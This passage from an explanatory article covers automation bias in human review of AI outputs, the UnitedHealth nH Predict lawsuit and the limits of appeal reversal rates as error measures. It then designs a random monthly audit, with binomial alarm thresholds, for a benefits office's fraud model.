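Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The table doesn't show how they would have done without a suggestion, so the bias may not explain the whole drop. The experiment also didn't use a real AI product, and 30 percent of the later suggestions were wrong, ten times the fraud model's error rate. A caseworker who has seen 97 good outputs in the last 100 has more reason to trust the next one, so the bias could well be stronger at the office, though the experiment didn't test this.

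Training people about AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Each worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group received error-free suggestions, while the other group's suggestions contained serious errors that the researchers had inserted. According to the protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, the graders did not know which group each physician was in.

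About 70 percent of the physicians consulted ChatGPT. The group given flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, NEJM Clinician reports. GPT-4o's age hardly affects the result, because the errors weren't its own. All the physicians had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped, only that they were still vulnerable to flawed suggestions afterward.

### When a second look helps

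Some reviewers resist bad advice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in 7 with the false marks. Among moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14. Very experienced readers gave that rating 19 times both with and without the false marks.

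This is a small study, but it suggests that expertise helps most when the reviewer can check the specific thing the system points to. With an aneurysm, the reviewer can look at the marked spot and see whether one is visible there. The radiologists in the earlier study of saliency maps, who got better at overruling a system when it was wrong, also had a marked spot to look at.

The office can also change which outputs its caseworkers review. If they review only flagged claims, the model's output will be wrong in about five of every eight, so they are unlikely to get into the habit of approving everything. They would do 7,600 reviews a year instead of 200,000 and still see 4,800 of the 6,000 errors. Sending caseworkers the claims on which the model's confidence is lowest concentrates errors in the same way.

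Reviewing fewer claims also limits the errors that reviewers introduce. Suppose caseworkers review everything and catch 70 percent of the errors, or 4,200. If they also wrongly overturn 2.2 percent of the 194,000 correct outputs, they add about as many errors as they remove. If they review only the flagged claims, they catch 3,360 errors, and even if they wrongly overturn a tenth of the 2,800 correct outputs that were flagged, they add 280.

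None of this helps with the 1,200 frauds a year that the model passes.

### Appeals and the nH Predict lawsuit

Appeals help an office find errors with little work of its own, because the people affected report them, but they can give a misleading error rate because people who appeal are not a random sample of those rejected. Suppose the office rejects all 7,600 flagged claims, and 5 percent of the 4,800 honest claimants appeal but only 1 percent of the 2,800 fraudsters do. That makes 240 honest appeals and 28 dishonest ones. If the office decides them all correctly, it reverses 90 percent of the rejections it reconsiders, though only 63 percent of all its rejections were wrong.

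In November 2023, patients and their families sued the American insurer UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a tool from its subsidiary naviHealth. They say the tool predicts how much care a patient should need after a hospital stay by comparing the patient with six million earlier ones. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth let these predictions override doctors, knew the tool had a "90% error rate", and relied on only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appealing.

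The 90 percent is the alleged share of challenged denials that were eventually reversed, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. The plaintiffs make this claim "upon information and belief", meaning they think it is true but don't claim to know it first-hand. For the 0.2 percent, they cite a study of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, but they had Medicare Advantage, a private alternative to the public insurance for older Americans. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies both allegations and says the reversal figure appears to relate to the whole market, including other insurers' plans.

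Even if both figures were right, they would barely narrow the range of possible error rates. Of 100,000 denials, patients would appeal 200 and win 180. Any number of the other 99,800 could be wrong, so the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 0.18 to 99.98 percent.

A lost appeal doesn't prove that the denial was correct either. According to the newsletter, the lead plaintiff, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle, and UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In its answer to the lawsuit, UnitedHealth accepts that somebody appealed on his behalf and that it didn't cover the later care. Anyone who estimated errors from reversals would count his denial as correct, although his family disputes that it was.

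No court has decided whether the allegations are true. In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims but let the plaintiffs argue that UnitedHealth broke its contracts, which said clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. UnitedHealth disputes that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) leaves that question for later. It requires the company to hand over documents about how the tool works and whether it was meant to replace doctors' judgment, but not the tool's data, rules or source code.

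The court has not yet allowed the case to proceed as a class action on behalf of other patients. In its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the US District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to request this and expected the case to be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. These dates may be delayed, because the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026), issued September 1, postponed the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence to October 14 and required both sides to propose changes to the other dates.

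Better figures come from *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG). It covers requests that 19 insurers handled in June 2024 for admission to skilled nursing facilities. The insurers denied 12 percent of the requests. Patients and their care providers appealed 18 percent of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95 percent of the appealed denials. For appealed denials by naviHealth, the share reversed was 97 percent, but that figure reflects everything naviHealth did with these requests, not the effect of nH Predict alone.

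At these rates, 10,000 requests lead to 1,200 denials, 216 appeals and about 205 reversals. If the insurers decided every appeal correctly, between 205 and 1,189 of the denials were wrong. If 300 were wrong and every approval was right, the insurers would have been 97 percent accurate over all requests, even though 95 percent of appeals succeeded. The figures support little more than HHS OIG's own conclusion that insurers initially denied some patients necessary care and that the denials nobody appealed are a cause for concern.

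Reversal rates are also a poor way to compare insurers. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* reports that insurers overturned 67 percent of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage and 43 percent in the federal marketplace. But the marketplace insurers had denied a larger share of standard requests, 18 percent compared with 12 percent. Their lower reversal rate may mean that they made better decisions, or that their customers appealed different kinds of denial.

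Appeals can also mislead the office about which group it wrongly flags most. In the earlier breakdown by type of income, irregular earners account for 2,920 of the 4,800 honest people flagged each year, or 61 percent. If 2 percent of them appeal, perhaps because they can't take time off work, and 20 percent of the others do, irregular earners will bring only 58 of the 434 successful appeals, or 13 percent.

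### Decisions whose outcome nobody learns

An honest claimant who accepts a rejection stays recorded as a fraud, and a fraudulent claim that the model passes stays recorded as honest because nobody investigates it. In the example with 240 successful appeals, the office's records for the year would show 240 errors in 200,000 decisions, an accuracy of 99.9 percent, although the true figure is still 97 percent. The records would also show 7,360 of the 7,600 flags as right, when only 2,800 were.

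If the supplier then retrains the model on these records, it will use 4,560 honest people as examples of fraud, and a test on the same records won't reveal the mistake.

Lenders have a harder version of this problem, because a rejected applicant never gets the chance to repay. The only sure way for a lender to find out how many rejected applicants would have repaid is to lend to a random sample of them. The benefits office has an easier task, because a claim was already honest or fraudulent when it was rejected. An investigator can often establish which it was afterwards, as Michigan's reviewers did with MiDAS's fraud findings. To measure missed frauds as well, somebody has to investigate claims that the model passed and nobody has complained about.

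### A monthly audit of random decisions

Suppose the office draws 300 of its roughly 16,700 decisions at random each month, including passed claims. Investigators work out the right answer for each one without seeing the model's output, so that automation bias can't affect them. The office then compares their answers with the model's. If the model's true error rate is still 3 percent, the audit should find about nine errors.

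The count will vary by luck, so the office needs a threshold for raising an alarm. The chance of at least 16 errors when the true rate is *p* comes from the binomial distribution:

P(16 or more) = Σ C(300, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(300 − *k*), summed from *k* = 16 to 300

Here C(300, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the 300 decisions are wrong.

| True error rate | Expected errors in 300 | Chance of an alarm that month |
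|---|---|---|
| 3% | 9 | about 2% |
| 4% | 12 | about 15% |
| 6% | 18 | about 70% |
| 9% | 27 | about 99% |

There would be a false alarm about once every four years. If the error rate doubled, the chance of an alarm within two months would be more than 90 percent. Lowering the threshold to 14 would catch a doubled rate in the first month about 86 percent of the time, but it would also cause a false alarm almost every year. After any alarm, the office can immediately draw another 300 decisions to see whether the high count repeats.

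At half a day per investigation, the audit would occupy about eight full-time investigators. That is a lot of staff for an office to assign to claims it has already decided, though the audit would cover under 2 percent of the year's claims.

The auditors' own mistakes can invalidate the calculation. If they miss 30 percent of the errors, as people did when targets were rare in the baggage task, a doubled error rate will produce about 12.6 recorded errors instead of 18, and the chance of an alarm will fall from about 70 percent to 20 percent. The office can measure how much its auditors miss by mixing in claims it already knows the model got wrong. But planted cases have a mixed record as a way to make people more attentive, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that they did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

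Monthly audits can easily miss a gradual rise in the error rate. If the rate rose from 3 to 4 percent, the model would make 2,000 more errors a year, but the monthly alarm would have only a 15 percent chance of sounding each month. The office should therefore also add up the errors found in the last twelve audits. Across those 3,600 decisions, it would expect 108 errors at 3 percent and 144 at 4 percent. An alarm set at 130 errors would have about a 2 percent chance of sounding if the rate were still 3 percent, and nearly a 90 percent chance once the rate had been 4 percent for a full year.

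The office can detect some kinds of drift just by counting flags. The model normally flags about 630 claims a month. In the earlier example, a charity gave prepaid phones to 5,000 honest claimants. If their claims were spread over the year, the model that relied on phone type would have flagged about 420 more claims a month, an increase that anyone who looked at the count would notice.

But the count doesn't show whether the extra flags are wrong. The Minnesota court's discovery order cites a Senate report which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The company may have wrongly denied many more claims, or it may previously have paid for care that patients didn't need. If fraudsters find a method that the model always passes, the number of flags may not change.

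### Small groups that the audit misses

Suppose an update to the scanning software raises the model's error rate on claims with handwritten letters from 3 to 30 percent. Such claims are 1 percent of the total, so the office makes 540 more wrong decisions a year, but the overall error rate rises only from 3 to 3.27 percent. An average audit includes three such claims, and the chance that it raises an alarm increases from about 2 to 4 percent.

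If a clerk marks handwritten letters as they arrive, the office can reserve 50 of its 300 monthly checks for them and draw the other 250 from all claims. A separate alarm for the handwritten letters, set at five errors as it was earlier for a sample of 50, would almost certainly catch the change in the first month.

Setting aside 50 checks for one group weakens the audit of everything else. With the remaining 250, the office can lower the main threshold to 14 errors and keep the false alarm rate at 2 percent, but the chance of catching a doubling of the overall error rate in one month drops to about 64 percent. That seems worthwhile for one or two groups that the office has reason to worry about, but five such groups would leave only 50 checks for the main audit. The office should also calculate its overall error rate from the 250 alone, or weight the handwritten letters so that they count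 for 1 percent of the total.

Oversampling can't help with a group that nobody has identified, such as the tenants of the landlord whose letterhead confuses the scanning software. He sends about 20 letters a year, and 3,600 random checks have a 30 percent chance of including at least one of them. Appeals are more useful here than for measuring error rates. If two of his tenants appeal and the caseworkers record why the office got each claim wrong, somebody may notice that both letters came from the same address.
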